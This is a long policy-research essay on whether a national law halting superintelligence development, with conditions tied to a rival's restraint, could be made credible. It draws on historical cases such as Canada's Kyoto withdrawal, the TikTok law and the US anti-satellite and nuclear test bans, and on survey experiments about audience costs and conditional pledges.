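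Harper won a majority in May 2011. In December his environment minister announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying this would save about C$14 billion it would otherwise spend to meet its target. The protocol allowed withdrawal with a year's notice, so Canada left lawfully. In June 2012 Parliament repealed the act in a budget bill of more than 400 pages. Ragusa's point that a repeal leaves little room for bargaining doesn't apply when a government can put the repeal in a bill its members have to support anyway.

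The act remained law for five years but had failed within about two months. Canada drew criticism abroad but faced no penalty. The Conservatives stayed in office until 2015 and won their largest election victory after ignoring the act for almost four years.

The American law against TikTok had stronger penalties and far broader support, but the executive set it aside even faster. President Biden signed it in April 2024, and it took effect on 19 January 2025. The app shut down for part of a day. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The White House opened its own TikTok account in August, and Trump extended the delay four times that year.

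In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. So the law changed who owned the business, but the president decided when and on what terms. The suspension did him little visible political harm. Apple, Google and the other companies that kept serving the app bore the legal risk, since a later administration might not honour his assurances.

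Veto points make this kind of abandonment harder to reverse. Congress could have passed another law to compel enforcement, but the president could have vetoed it. In the earlier example, a president would need both chambers to agree to repeal the halt, but could stop enforcing it without the agreement of either. Congress may also not want to fight the president, particularly when the public likes the result, as many of TikTok's users did.

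B would probably notice if A's president openly suspended the Halt Act, but might take much longer to discover that the president was undermining it by leaving inspectors' posts empty or accepting implausible company reports.

### Laws that survived

New Zealand's nuclear-free law had few of the protections against repeal that political scientists look for. In 1987 David Lange's Labour government used its majority in a single-chamber parliament to ban nuclear weapons from the country and nuclear-powered ships from its waters. The National Party opposed the law. The United States had suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand over the policy in 1986, so keeping the law meant going without that commitment.

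Opposing the law had become a liability with voters, and National changed its position in 1990, shortly before winning an election. It then left the law alone through nine years in government. Several later governments have kept the law, and it is still in force. Repealing it became less beneficial as relations with Washington recovered. An American warship visited in 2016, after the prime minister had satisfied himself that the ship complied with the law.

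The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 started with much more support, passing its final vote in the Commons by 463 to 3. It committed the government to a long-term target and a series of five-year limits on emissions, and created an independent committee to report on progress. In 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the target from an 80 percent cut by 2050 to net zero. The High Court has also enforced the act's procedures, ruling in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, whereas the Canadian court had declined to judge whether a plan was adequate.

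The act remains law, but the agreement behind it has broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Britain has few veto points, so the act would have little protection from a determined majority.

Prohibition in the United States had far stronger legal protection than an ordinary law because it was part of the Constitution. It took effect in 1920, and Congress and the states still repealed it in 1933. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) studies the campaign against it as one of the three largest since 1900 to repeal domestic measures of Congress. The other two targeted the Affordable Care Act and section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states restrict agreements that require workers to support a union. Neither of these statutes was repealed.

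Prohibition depended on state as well as federal enforcement, and some states had little interest in enforcing it. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923. By contrast, section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act gave states a power many wanted. Mayhew and Yan count nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 that called for repealing all or part of the act, yet section 14b survived. By 2023, 26 states had laws that relied on it.

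### What separates the two groups

The six main cases differ most in whether anyone in a position to end the law expected to suffer for it.

| Law | Support when it passed | Who stood to lose if it ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Kyoto act | Opposition parties only | Environmental groups, with little power over the government | Ignored within months, repealed after 5 years |
| Australia's carbon price | Majority of two in the lower house | Clean-energy investors, but households kept their compensation | Repealed 2 years after it began |
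| UK fixed-term act | Two coalition parties | Mainly the smaller coalition party | Bypassed after 8 years, repealed after 10 |
| US TikTok law | Large majorities in both parties | No organised group comparable to the app's users | Suspended one day after it took effect |
| New Zealand's nuclear-free law | Labour's majority | Any party that voters blamed for the repeal | In force since 1987 |
| UK Climate Change Act | Nearly every member who voted | Clean-energy investors and the parties' own reputations | In force since 2008, with repeal now a Conservative promise |

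Cross-party votes at passage are a poor guide to whether a law will last. The TikTok law had them, while the New Zealand law passed without them and survived because the opposing party later decided to accept it. The Affordable Care Act also passed on a party-line vote, and survived partly because repeal would have taken health coverage from voters in states that Republicans represented.

Organised beneficiaries seem more reliable, but only if they depend on the part of the law that needs protecting. Australian households benefited from tax cuts that Abbott could keep when his government repealed the carbon price. Sunk investment has the same limitation. British wind farms usually have separate price guarantee contracts, which repealing the Climate Change Act would not by itself cancel, so their owners have less at stake in the act than the scale of their investment suggests.

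Six well-known laws are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since people study them partly because of how they turned out. None of the governments was giving up anything like superintelligence. Canada avoided a bill of C$14 billion, and New Zealand lost a defence commitment but faced no obvious threat of invasion.

A halt law would start with the same political disadvantages as the carbon price. Its benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread across everyone and hard to see, while the companies that could profit from repeal would be few, rich and well organised. Public fear of superintelligence might protect the law, as public feeling protected New Zealand's, if the fear lasted. Other American laws became less likely to be repealed after a decade, as people came to depend on them. Time might protect a halt law less, because chips would keep improving during the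 halt and a country that left could build superintelligence more easily.

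## What experiments show about broken promises and conditional offers

New Zealand's nuclear-free law survived partly because politicians expected voters to punish anyone who repealed it. It is hard to tell from the history alone whether those voters cared more about the broken commitment or about the policy itself. Experimenters can separate these motives by giving randomly chosen groups stories that differ in one detail. They can also test whether conditional offers persuade anyone abroad, which matters because even a credible Halt Act fails if B doesn't halt.

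### Audience costs and the first experiment

Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs help make leaders' threats believable, because they give a leader who is bluffing more to lose. He expected voters to resent the damage to their country's credibility and honour, whatever they thought about the dispute itself. Other scholars later extended the argument to international agreements. The argument would also apply to the Halt Act if A's voters would punish repeal and B knew it.

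The argument is hard to test on real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007) avoided this problem in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* with a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults. They all read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The president who made the empty threat did 16 percentage points worse with the public, even though the United States stayed out in both versions. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew if the president had escalated further before backing down.

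Only one president made a threat, so the two versions differ in more than consistency. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that part of the penalty comes from people who dislike the threat itself. A study that compared repealing a halt law with never passing one would have the same flaw, since some people would object to the original law.

The penalty for backing down also matters only in comparison with the penalty for following through. Trager and Vavreck (2011) note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. They therefore measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. A's leaders would have to make a similar comparison. If repealing the Halt Act would lose them 12 points of approval, but keeping it while voters believed B was cheating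 would lose them 15, they would do better to repeal it.

### Promises to hold back

Tomz tested a broken threat to act, whereas a government that repeals a halt breaks a promise not to act. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) compared the two in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, with 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In another invasion scenario, the president either threatened to intervene or promised to stay out, then kept or broke that commitment. In some versions, a president who changed course explained that new information had come in.

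| What the president did | Approval with no explanation | Approval if the president cited new information | Approval of a president who reached the same outcome consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened | 41% | 51% | 53% |

Without an explanation, breaking the threat reduced approval by 22 points and breaking the promise reduced it by 12. Repealing the Halt Act is more like breaking the promise, so A should expect the smaller penalty.

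Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. When the president gave no explanation, people were 8 points more likely to assume that new information lay behind a broken promise than behind a broken threat. People may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", whereas the threat specified exactly what would trigger American action. If the second reason is right, precise drafting could raise the penalty for repeal, though the experiment did not test this. Voters would more easily recognise a breach if a release condition specified when their government may resume development.

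Follow-up questions suggested that people disapproved of both kinds of inconsistency largely because they thought other countries would be less likely to believe future American threats and promises. Their views of the president's competence mattered less. The participants were younger and more educated than Americans in general (86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of adults), but the researchers found similar results within subgroups.

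### New information as an excuse

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that new information could excuse a broken threat. In their experiment, 39 percent of people approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, and 33 percent approved of one who had stayed out from the start. Citing new information eliminated the penalty for backing down, though the difference between the two presidents was not statistically significant. In the later experiment by Levy and colleagues, the same excuse made backing down more popular than consistently staying out. It also recovered 10 of the 12 points that a president lost by breaking a promise to stay out.

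This is a serious problem for a law with a release condition, because a government that wanted to resume development could claim to have secret intelligence about a project in B. Suppose A's revocation cost consists entirely of audience costs and comes to 2.4, enough to outweigh the temptation of 2 in the original halt game. An excuse that removed five-sixths of that cost, as in the experiment, would leave 0.4, which is too little to outweigh the temptation.

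The experiment probably makes excuses look more effective than they would be in practice. Participants read that military experts agreed with the president, and nobody in the story disputed the new information. In a follow-up survey, the researchers tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty. They did not test an excuse that a respected inspector publicly contradicted. A's government might face such a contradiction if the Halt Act had an independent body decide whether B had broken its ban.

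New information could also excuse A from carrying out its threat to resume. If B broke its ban and A's president then refused to race, citing new evidence about the danger, A's voters might well approve.

### Whether voters care about the promise or the policy

In a survey experiment reported in his 2014 article *Promises or Policies?*, Stephen Chaudoin told some participants that a restriction on trade would break an international agreement. This information had the most effect on people without firm views about trade. People who strongly favoured or opposed restrictions mostly judged the decision by whether they liked the policy.

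Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found a more encouraging result for the Paris climate agreement, which relies on social pressure rather than formal penalties. In experiments they published in 2022, criticism from foreign countries increased Americans' support for complying with the agreement. The criticism had a larger effect when the United States had partly complied than when it had done nothing. B might therefore be able to increase A's revocation cost by publicly objecting when A started to weaken its halt.

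Party loyalty could reduce the penalty if voters excused their own side. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, with an experiment during the transition after the 2016 election. Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump about equally for backing down from a threat. He could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

Revocation cost includes any penalty from A's voters, whether they would be punishing a broken promise or a dangerous policy, so B doesn't need to know which. But the reason affects how long the penalty would last. A penalty for repeal that comes mainly from voters' fear of superintelligence will shrink if that fear fades, even though A's promise to B has not changed.

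In these experiments, the president who breaks a commitment is the same one who made it, but a law may outlast the government that passed it. Tony Abbott, for instance, had promised voters that he would repeal Australia's carbon price, so keeping it would have broken his word. Voters' dislike of inconsistency could therefore protect or endanger a halt, depending on what the new government had promised in its campaign.

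### The historians' objection

Some scholars doubt that audience costs have much influence on real leaders. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for evidence of them in crises since 1945 and reported in 2011 that they had found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders prefer to keep their options open, so they rarely make unambiguous threats.
- Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's actions match earlier statements.
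- Voters who care about national honour want their leader to stand firm whether or not the leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments often do not see a democracy's domestic politics in the way the theory assumes.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. He looked for cases in which a leader's public commitment convinced an opponent because backing down would have hurt the leader politically at home. He found little evidence that this was decisive in any of the crises.

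Defenders of the theory reply that historians would rarely see audience costs even if they were large. A leader who expects to lose 30 points for an empty threat won't make one, and a foreign government that expects the threat to be carried out may give way. Either way, the leader doesn't back down, so voters have nothing to punish. This is a good answer to the claim that audience costs don't exist, but it doesn't explain why the records of what opponents said to each other contain so few references to them.

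Experiments with politicians provide more direct evidence. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they believed that defying the public would hurt them politically. This shows that politicians pay attention to what voters want, but not that voters care much about consistency, which Snyder and Borghard doubted in their second point.

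A halt law would overcome the first of their four reasons, because a statute that bans an activity and states when the ban ends is far less ambiguous than most diplomatic warnings. The fourth is harder to answer. B's leaders may have no experience of losing an election, and might not believe that A's government would give up a decisive technology to avoid losing one. They could also cite Canada's Kyoto act and the TikTok law, which governments ignored without much visible punishment. So B would be unwise to rely on audience costs alone, but these could still add something to a revocation cost made up mainly of other losses.

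### A conditional offer in the laboratory

Audience costs help make a promise believable, but a believable offer can still fail to change anyone's behaviour. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) studied this in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, using a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. Each player could contribute to a fund that benefited all four, and the leader could promise a contribution that depended on what the followers did.

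A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a promise might work. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 to every player, so a contributor gets back less than half of each token. The leader promises to contribute 10 tokens if every follower contributes 5. A follower who expects the other two to contribute has this choice:

- If the follower contributes, the fund holds 25 tokens and pays each player 10. After subtracting the 5 tokens contributed, the follower is 5 ahead.
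- If the follower refuses, the leader's condition fails. The fund holds only the other followers' 10 tokens, and the follower is 4 ahead.

The follower should therefore contribute. But if the leader keeps the promise only with probability p, contributing is worth 1 + 4p, which is at least 4 only if p is at least 75 percent. If the leader promised only 5 tokens, the follower would refuse, because contributing would be worth 3 even if the leader was certain to pay.

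Helland and colleagues tested both factors: whether the leader's promise was credible and whether keeping it would make a substantial difference to the followers. Each could increase contributions, but the effect was significant only if the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. In the simplified version, the leader's gain should not affect what a selfish follower does, but real followers evidently took it into account, perhaps because they resented a bargain that mostly benefited someone else.

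This result is discouraging for a country that leads in AI. If A proposes a halt while it is ahead, A keeps its lead and B gives up the chance to catch up. B might see A as the main beneficiary and refuse even if it fully believes the Halt Act. A might get a better response if it shared some of the gains, for example by giving B access to the AI systems that the halt still allowed.

Leading by example is an alternative to a conditional promise. In *Leading by example to protect the environment*, van der Heijden and Moxnes (2013) studied a game in which players' choices harmed the whole group, as pollution does. A leader's example influenced the others more when it cost the leader more, but leaders set better examples when doing so cost them less. A release condition involves the same trade-off, since stopping first might impress B more, but A's legislature would be less likely to agree to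 it.

### Conditional pledges and foreign opinion

The most direct evidence about conditional offers comes from the three experiments by Aklin and colleagues. In October 2021, just before a United Nations climate conference, they surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of ten countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper's introduction also lists Turkey, but its research design and results cover only these ten.

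In one experiment, people read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30 percent by 2030, and said how much their own country should promise. Later they read about another country's pledge, which the researchers had based on that answer. Someone who had answered 40 percent might read that the other country had promised 30, 40 or 50 percent regardless of what others did, or that it had promised 30 or 40 percent unconditionally and another 10 if other countries agreed to the same. Everyone then said again how much their own country should promise.

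Only the foreign country's unconditional pledge of 50 percent made people want a slightly larger cut at home. Adding a conditional 10 percent to an unconditional 40 did not. People wanted a smaller cut at home when the foreign country promised 30 percent plus a conditional 10 than when it promised 40 percent outright. Whether people thought the other country was similar to their own made no consistent difference. The researchers excluded Germany from these results because of an error in its survey.

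Another experiment asked people to choose which of two hypothetical developing countries should have priority for financial and technical help. A conditional pledge usually reduced support for a country compared with an unconditional pledge of the same total size. It increased support only if the country also promised large unconditional cuts, which is currently rare.

Conditions were more popular when people judged their own country's pledges. People preferred their country to carry out modest pledges whatever others did, but for the most ambitious pledges, making the last 10 percent conditional increased support by about 5 points. Halting superintelligence would be a demanding promise, so a condition might help A's legislators pass the law even if it did nothing to persuade B's public.

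Aklin and colleagues asked people what they wanted their own governments to do, but did not ask how likely the other country was to keep its word. The experiments therefore do not show whether people doubted the conditional pledges or believed them and did not care. The foreign-pledge experiment also did not include a wholly conditional promise, which is what a halt law with only a start condition would be.

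Many participants may also have misunderstood the offers. The researchers described a country that would cut 20 percent by itself and another 10 if others acted, and asked how much it would cut if the others did not act. Only 68 percent correctly chose 20 percent rather than 30. If everyone who didn't know guessed, about half of them would have been right by luck, so only 36 percent would have understood the offer. The main results were similar among people who answered correctly, but that group would then include many lucky guessers. A halt law with two release conditions and a list of definitions would be even harder for the public to follow.

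### Why the climate studies disagree

In a survey by Aklin and colleagues, only unconditional climate pledges increased foreign ambition. Heitzig and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, blaming free-riding under the Paris Agreement on most national pledges being unconditional and proposing binding conditional ones. Both could be right, because Heitzig and colleagues assume governments that weigh costs and benefits under binding commitments, whereas the survey asked members of the public about pledges that nobody could enforce.

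The public also doesn't seem to treat climate change as a prisoner's dilemma. Aklin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of opinion in 26 countries by Tingley and Tomz. People wanted their own country to do more when others did more, but there was little sign that they wanted it to do less when others did less. Later studies differ on how much reciprocity matters. One found that some Americans, but almost no one in China, would cooperate only if others did.

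In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) estimated how much an emission cut by one major actor, such as the European Union, would reduce the cost of cutting emissions for others, such as the United States or China. A cut by any of them made cuts cheaper for all the others, which widened the range of possible agreements. But the savings alone seemed too small to persuade another government to change its policy much. Domestic politics tended to make agreement harder by giving extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policies.

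On these estimates, a conditional offer could fail even if everyone believed it. Credibility helps only if the promised action is worth enough to the other side, as in the simplified laboratory game. Climate policy may be an unusually hard case, because one country's cut has little effect on another country's costs. In the halt game, A's decision has a large effect on B. When T = 2, B loses 1 by halting if A races, but gains 1 by halting if A halts. A credible offer could therefore change B's decision about AI, even though similar offers have done little for the climate.

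The popularity of unconditional climate pledges may not carry over to AI either, because an unconditional halt to AI development might give a country's rivals a military advantage. A country that cuts its emissions while others pollute pays for a benefit that everyone shares, but it doesn't give its rivals that advantage.

Actual policies may persuade governments more than pledges do. Aklin and colleagues cite a 2022 working paper by Sam Rowan, which found that countries made more ambitious climate pledges when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners merely pledged more. This is a correlation, and countries that trade with each other may respond to the same pressures. The finding still suggests that a halt already in force would impress B more than a law that would take effect only if B acted.

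### What an experiment on a halt law would need to vary

None of these experiments tested the repeal of a statute. Their participants judged a president who broke a threat, a promise or an international agreement, or judged pledges that were still in place. Repealing a law involves many legislators and a public debate, which might make the breach more conspicuous or spread the blame. An experiment on the Halt Act would need to describe an actual repeal and compare it with keeping the same law. It would also need to vary several features of the story:

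| Feature | Versions to compare | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the commitment | Speech, unconditional law, start condition, release condition | Whether a statute adds anything to a leader's word, and whether a condition weakens it |
| Who ends the halt | The government that passed it, or a newly elected one | Whether the penalty survives a change of government |
| How the halt ends | Repeal, waiver, non-enforcement | Whether a less visible method avoids the penalty |
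| B's conduct | Complying, cheating, disputed | Whether voters excuse a justified response but punish a first breach |
| A's explanation | None, secret intelligence, intelligence that inspectors reject | Whether independent inspectors can defeat a false excuse |
| The prize | A modest economic gain, lasting military dominance | Whether the penalty falls as temptation rises |

The last comparison matters most for credibility. If A's voters would punish a repeal that brought a modest gain but welcome one that brought lasting dominance, audience costs would disappear when B most needed them. That result would support Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters. They also cite research showing that other countries are more likely to believe a state's reassurances if it has a reputation for restraint. An experiment could therefore vary whether A had kept similar promises in the past.

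Testing each of the table's 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations in a separate group would take almost 160,000 participants, assuming about 370 people per group, as in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. Aklin and colleagues avoided this in two of their experiments by randomly varying several features at once and asking each person to choose between three pairs of pledges. The same method would work for halt laws.

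Even a simpler experiment would need large groups to measure how the penalty changes. If approval is close to 50 percent and each group has 370 people, the margin of error is about 7 points for a single penalty and about 10 points for the difference between two penalties, such as those for the original government and a new one. Reducing the 10-point margin to 5 would take roughly 1,500 people in each of four groups.

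Surveying only A's voters would leave out the people the law is supposed to reassure. Researchers would also need to show the Halt Act to people in B and C, ask how likely A is to keep it, and ask whether their own country should halt in response. The answers to the first question would be direct estimates of p, the probability that A keeps its law.

Former officials and military officers would be better participants than the general public, though researchers would find fewer of them. A 2022 study by David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg used this approach for climate policy. The experts they surveyed tended to find the boldest national pledges the most credible, and thought that whether a country would keep its pledge depended heavily on the quality of its political institutions. Experts on AI and security might judge pledges to halt differently, because a country that trusted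 a pledge that was then broken could lose far more than it would in climate policy.

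## Two American weapons-testing bans conditioned on foreign restraint

None of these experiments involved a law in force, but Congress has twice passed a ban with a release condition much like the one A could write into its Halt Act. From December 1985, American law forbade tests of an anti-satellite weapon against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. That ban lapsed in 1988, when the Soviet Union still had not resumed testing. A 1992 law forbids underground nuclear tests unless a foreign state carries one out. India did so in 1998, but the United States did not resume testing.

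### Moscow's pause and the first American limits

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon, and the United States was developing a better one. The Soviet weapon entered its target's orbit, took up to three hours to approach and exploded nearby. The American weapon was a small homing device that destroyed a satellite by colliding with it. It rode on a missile launched by an F-15 fighter at high altitude. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012), the American weapon could strike faster than the Soviet one and with fewer limits on timing.

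On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told nine visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon into space. The official text, in Issraelyan's *Letter Dated 25 August 1983 Addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*, limits this moratorium to as long as other countries refrain from "stationing" such weapons there. Moscow's pledge was therefore also conditional, although it was only an announcement. It required little immediate sacrifice, since the Soviet Union had last tested its weapon in June 1982. NZPA-Reuter reported in *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* that Western military experts thought Andropov had timed the pledge to coincide with the first American test.

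Congress began with conditions that the president could satisfy alone. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how they developed. For fiscal 1984 (October 1983 to September 1984), Congress allowed tests against objects in space only if President Reagan certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate a ban and that the tests were necessary for national security. In 1984 the House voted for a stricter rule requiring the president to certify that the Soviet Union or another foreign power had tested first. The Senate preferred to rely on the president's assurances. Their compromise for fiscal 1985 required four such assurances, ruled out any test before 1 March 1985 and allowed at most three that fiscal year.

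Reagan gave the four assurances on 20 August 1985. One was that the United States was negotiating in good faith for the strictest limits consistent with its security. The same statement (Reagan Library, 1985) says that a comprehensive ban would be neither verifiable nor in the national interest. The conditions had delayed testing but could not stop a president who wanted to test.

The Soviet government announced that a test against a target in space would release it from its pledge. According to TASS, the Soviet news agency, the White House replied that this was of "little importance" in practice because the Soviet weapon was already operational. Both statements appear in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Worldwide Report* (1985), a collection of translated broadcasts and articles. On 13 September the American missile destroyed an ageing research satellite.

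The Soviet Union did not resume testing. In April 1986, seven months after the United States had tested against a target in space, the Soviet press agency Novosti warned that Moscow would have to end its moratorium if the United States conducted such a test, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*.

### A ban that depended on Moscow

George Brown, a California Democrat, had meanwhile persuaded the House to try the stricter rule again. On 26 June 1985 the House voted 229 to 193 to ban tests against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Reagan could always declare that tests were necessary, but he could not truthfully certify that the Soviet Union had resumed testing unless it had done so.

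The House debate centered on how Moscow would react, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House*. Supporters said American tests would push the Soviet Union to develop a similar weapon, and one called the existing pause "tacit arms control". Opponents said that if the United States gave up its tests in advance, it would have nothing to trade at the Geneva arms talks.

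The ban became law on 19 December 1985, according to Hunter's *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World* (1995). The Air Force had just put two target satellites into orbit for its next tests and now could not use them. Reagan opposed the ban, but Congress had attached it to a large spending bill. The House supported it again in August 1986, by 222 votes to 197 according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 748* (1986), and in May 1987, by 229 to 188. The Senate rejected a similar amendment in 1986, so the ban probably survived because the House insisted on it when the two chambers negotiated the military budget.

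The Air Force soon looked for tests that the ban's wording did not cover. In early 1986, *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, in the Los Angeles Times, said the Air Force wanted to run two or three tests in which the missile would lock on to the heat of stars. These would honour the ban on tests against objects in space while keeping "at least some momentum for the program", according to an unnamed source. The defence secretary had not yet approved the plan, but the Union of Concerned Scientists records that the Air Force continued testing without aiming at anything in orbit. Peace Magazine (1986) doubted that such tests could give the Air Force much confidence in the weapon, which would mean that the ban still prevented the most important tests.

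Reagan's main objection was that the ban left the Soviet Union with the only operational anti-satellite weapon. In March 1986 he complained that the ban also weakened American negotiators and was causing many of the U.S. anti-satellite program's problems. In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), the White House asked Congress to let the ban end and described its plans for three tests against targets in space in 1988.

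### How the ban lapsed

In February 1988, before Congress abandoned the ban, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the F-15 missile program, blaming the restrictions on testing. Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican who had worked with Brown on the ban, said that the program had also suffered from many development problems. He had good reason to credit the ban for the cancellation, so his remark deserves some weight. The program's estimated cost had also risen from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion in 1985.

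On 28 April 1988 Brown asked the House to make the ban indefinite, still on the condition that the Soviet Union did not test. He lost by 197 votes to 205, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*.

Hunter reports that Brown thought some members might have contributed to the defeat because they disliked a permanent restriction, thought it unnecessary once the missile was gone, or trusted Reagan to seek an agreement now that he was negotiating seriously with Moscow. Brown put more weight on lobbying by the White House, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force, which increasingly wanted to be able to fight in space.

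The House was still willing to pass conditional bans. In the same military bill, it voted 214 to 186 to ban all but the smallest nuclear tests, subject to conditions on Soviet conduct, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. It also voted 212 to 195 against adding $100 million for a ground-based anti-satellite weapon. These votes fit Brown's first two explanations better than a sudden enthusiasm for anti-satellite weapons.

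The last renewal covered fiscal 1988, so the ban would have lapsed on 30 September 1988, less than three years after it began. The Soviet Union was still abstaining. Hunter's 1991–92 study found that it had not tested its weapon since 1982, and Russia, which inherited the weapon, retired it in 1993, so the release condition was never met. Opponents of a permanent ban would have had to get a repeal past the usual veto points, but because this ban expired every year, they only had to win one close vote in the House.

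### A nuclear ban that any country could lift

The nuclear law had no expiry date. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. Its central clause, still in the U.S. Code, prohibits American underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition is lifted.

This condition was much easier to meet than the one on anti-satellite tests. A test by any foreign state could meet it, even a small country whose tests had little bearing on American security. An Indian test could have ended the American ban even if Russia had not tested. The clause doesn't require a presidential finding, and it doesn't restore the ban if testing stops.

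India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The clause's plain wording therefore lifted the ban in 1998. Congress re-enacted the wording in January 2013 without changing the 1996 date, so the earlier tests still met its condition. Even if a court had treated the re-enactment as a new ban, North Korea's test that February would have ended it within six weeks.

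The same section of the code forbids spending on the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. That restriction has no release condition, and foreign tests have not affected it.

The United States nevertheless continued its moratorium on nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) recounts that successive presidents still said they would not test. The Trump administration's nuclear policy review of 2018 and the Biden administration's of 2022 both repeated this. By then the moratorium was a policy that a president could change without asking Congress to repeal a law.

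### The 2025 order and the time needed to resume

In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell clause no longer barred such tests, but it was hard to tell what he had ordered. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was still unclear what policy change, if any, would follow.

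Matching Britain and France would change nothing, because they don't conduct tests that produce a nuclear yield either. By May 2024 the United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments since the moratorium began. These produce no self-sustaining chain reaction, and neither the moratorium nor the treaty forbids them. Matching Russia might allow small nuclear explosions, since the State Department has said since 2019 that Russia conducted experiments with a yield above zero.

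American officials have also questioned whether China is keeping its own moratorium. The State Department complained in its 2025 report of a lack of transparency about Chinese testing, and the August 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service's report cites Pentagon concern that China might be preparing to use its Lop Nur test site year-round. Suspicions about secrecy and preparation are much harder to judge than India's announced tests. According to a National Academies study, Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small nuclear explosions, so they could disagree with the United States about whether a test had taken place.

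The United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume underground explosions, according to the official estimate. If preparations began on the day of Trump's announcement, the first test would come between October 2027 and October 2028. The absence of an explosion by the end of 2026 therefore does not show whether the order ended the moratorium.

The estimate depends partly on political choices. The National Academies found in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules accounted for more of the delay than restoring equipment did. A president could declare a national emergency and waive those rules. But the government has not funded test readiness as a separate program since fiscal 2010, and relies on other weapons research to maintain the necessary skills and equipment.

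### Why the moratorium outlasted the legal ban

One explanation is that the United States has had little need to test. It conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and since 1993 it has checked its weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. The heads of the three nuclear laboratories and the commander of the strategic forces assess the weapons every year. In 2024 the official in charge of the nuclear stockpile said there were "no technical reasons" to test. New warhead designs could change that, and some analysts expect them to create pressure to resume explosive testing.

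Another explanation is fear of what other countries would do. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in November 2025 that Russia and China would gain more than the United States from a return to testing. They have tested less and have weaker computational tools, so new explosions would help them catch up. This would also explain why the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea had so little effect on American policy. Those tests met the release condition, but an American test would still have given Russia and China a reason to resume, putting the American advantage at risk.

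The drawbacks of testing are a weaker explanation. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz has warned that explosions would endanger the health and economy of Nevada, where the test site is, and local opposition could make a test politically damaging for a president. But avoiding tests is expensive. For fiscal 2026 the government requested $4.2 billion for the research program that supports both maintaining the weapons without explosions and staying ready to test. The long restart time may also result from the moratorium, since presidents who did not expect to test had little reason to pay for faster preparation.

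The last explanation is a norm, meaning a shared expectation that responsible states don't test. By December 2025, 187 states had signed the test ban treaty and 178 had ratified it. This explanation fits the fact that American presidents kept the moratorium even after the Senate refused to make it a treaty obligation. But a president who saw no need to test would have done the same, and India, Pakistan and North Korea tested despite the norm.

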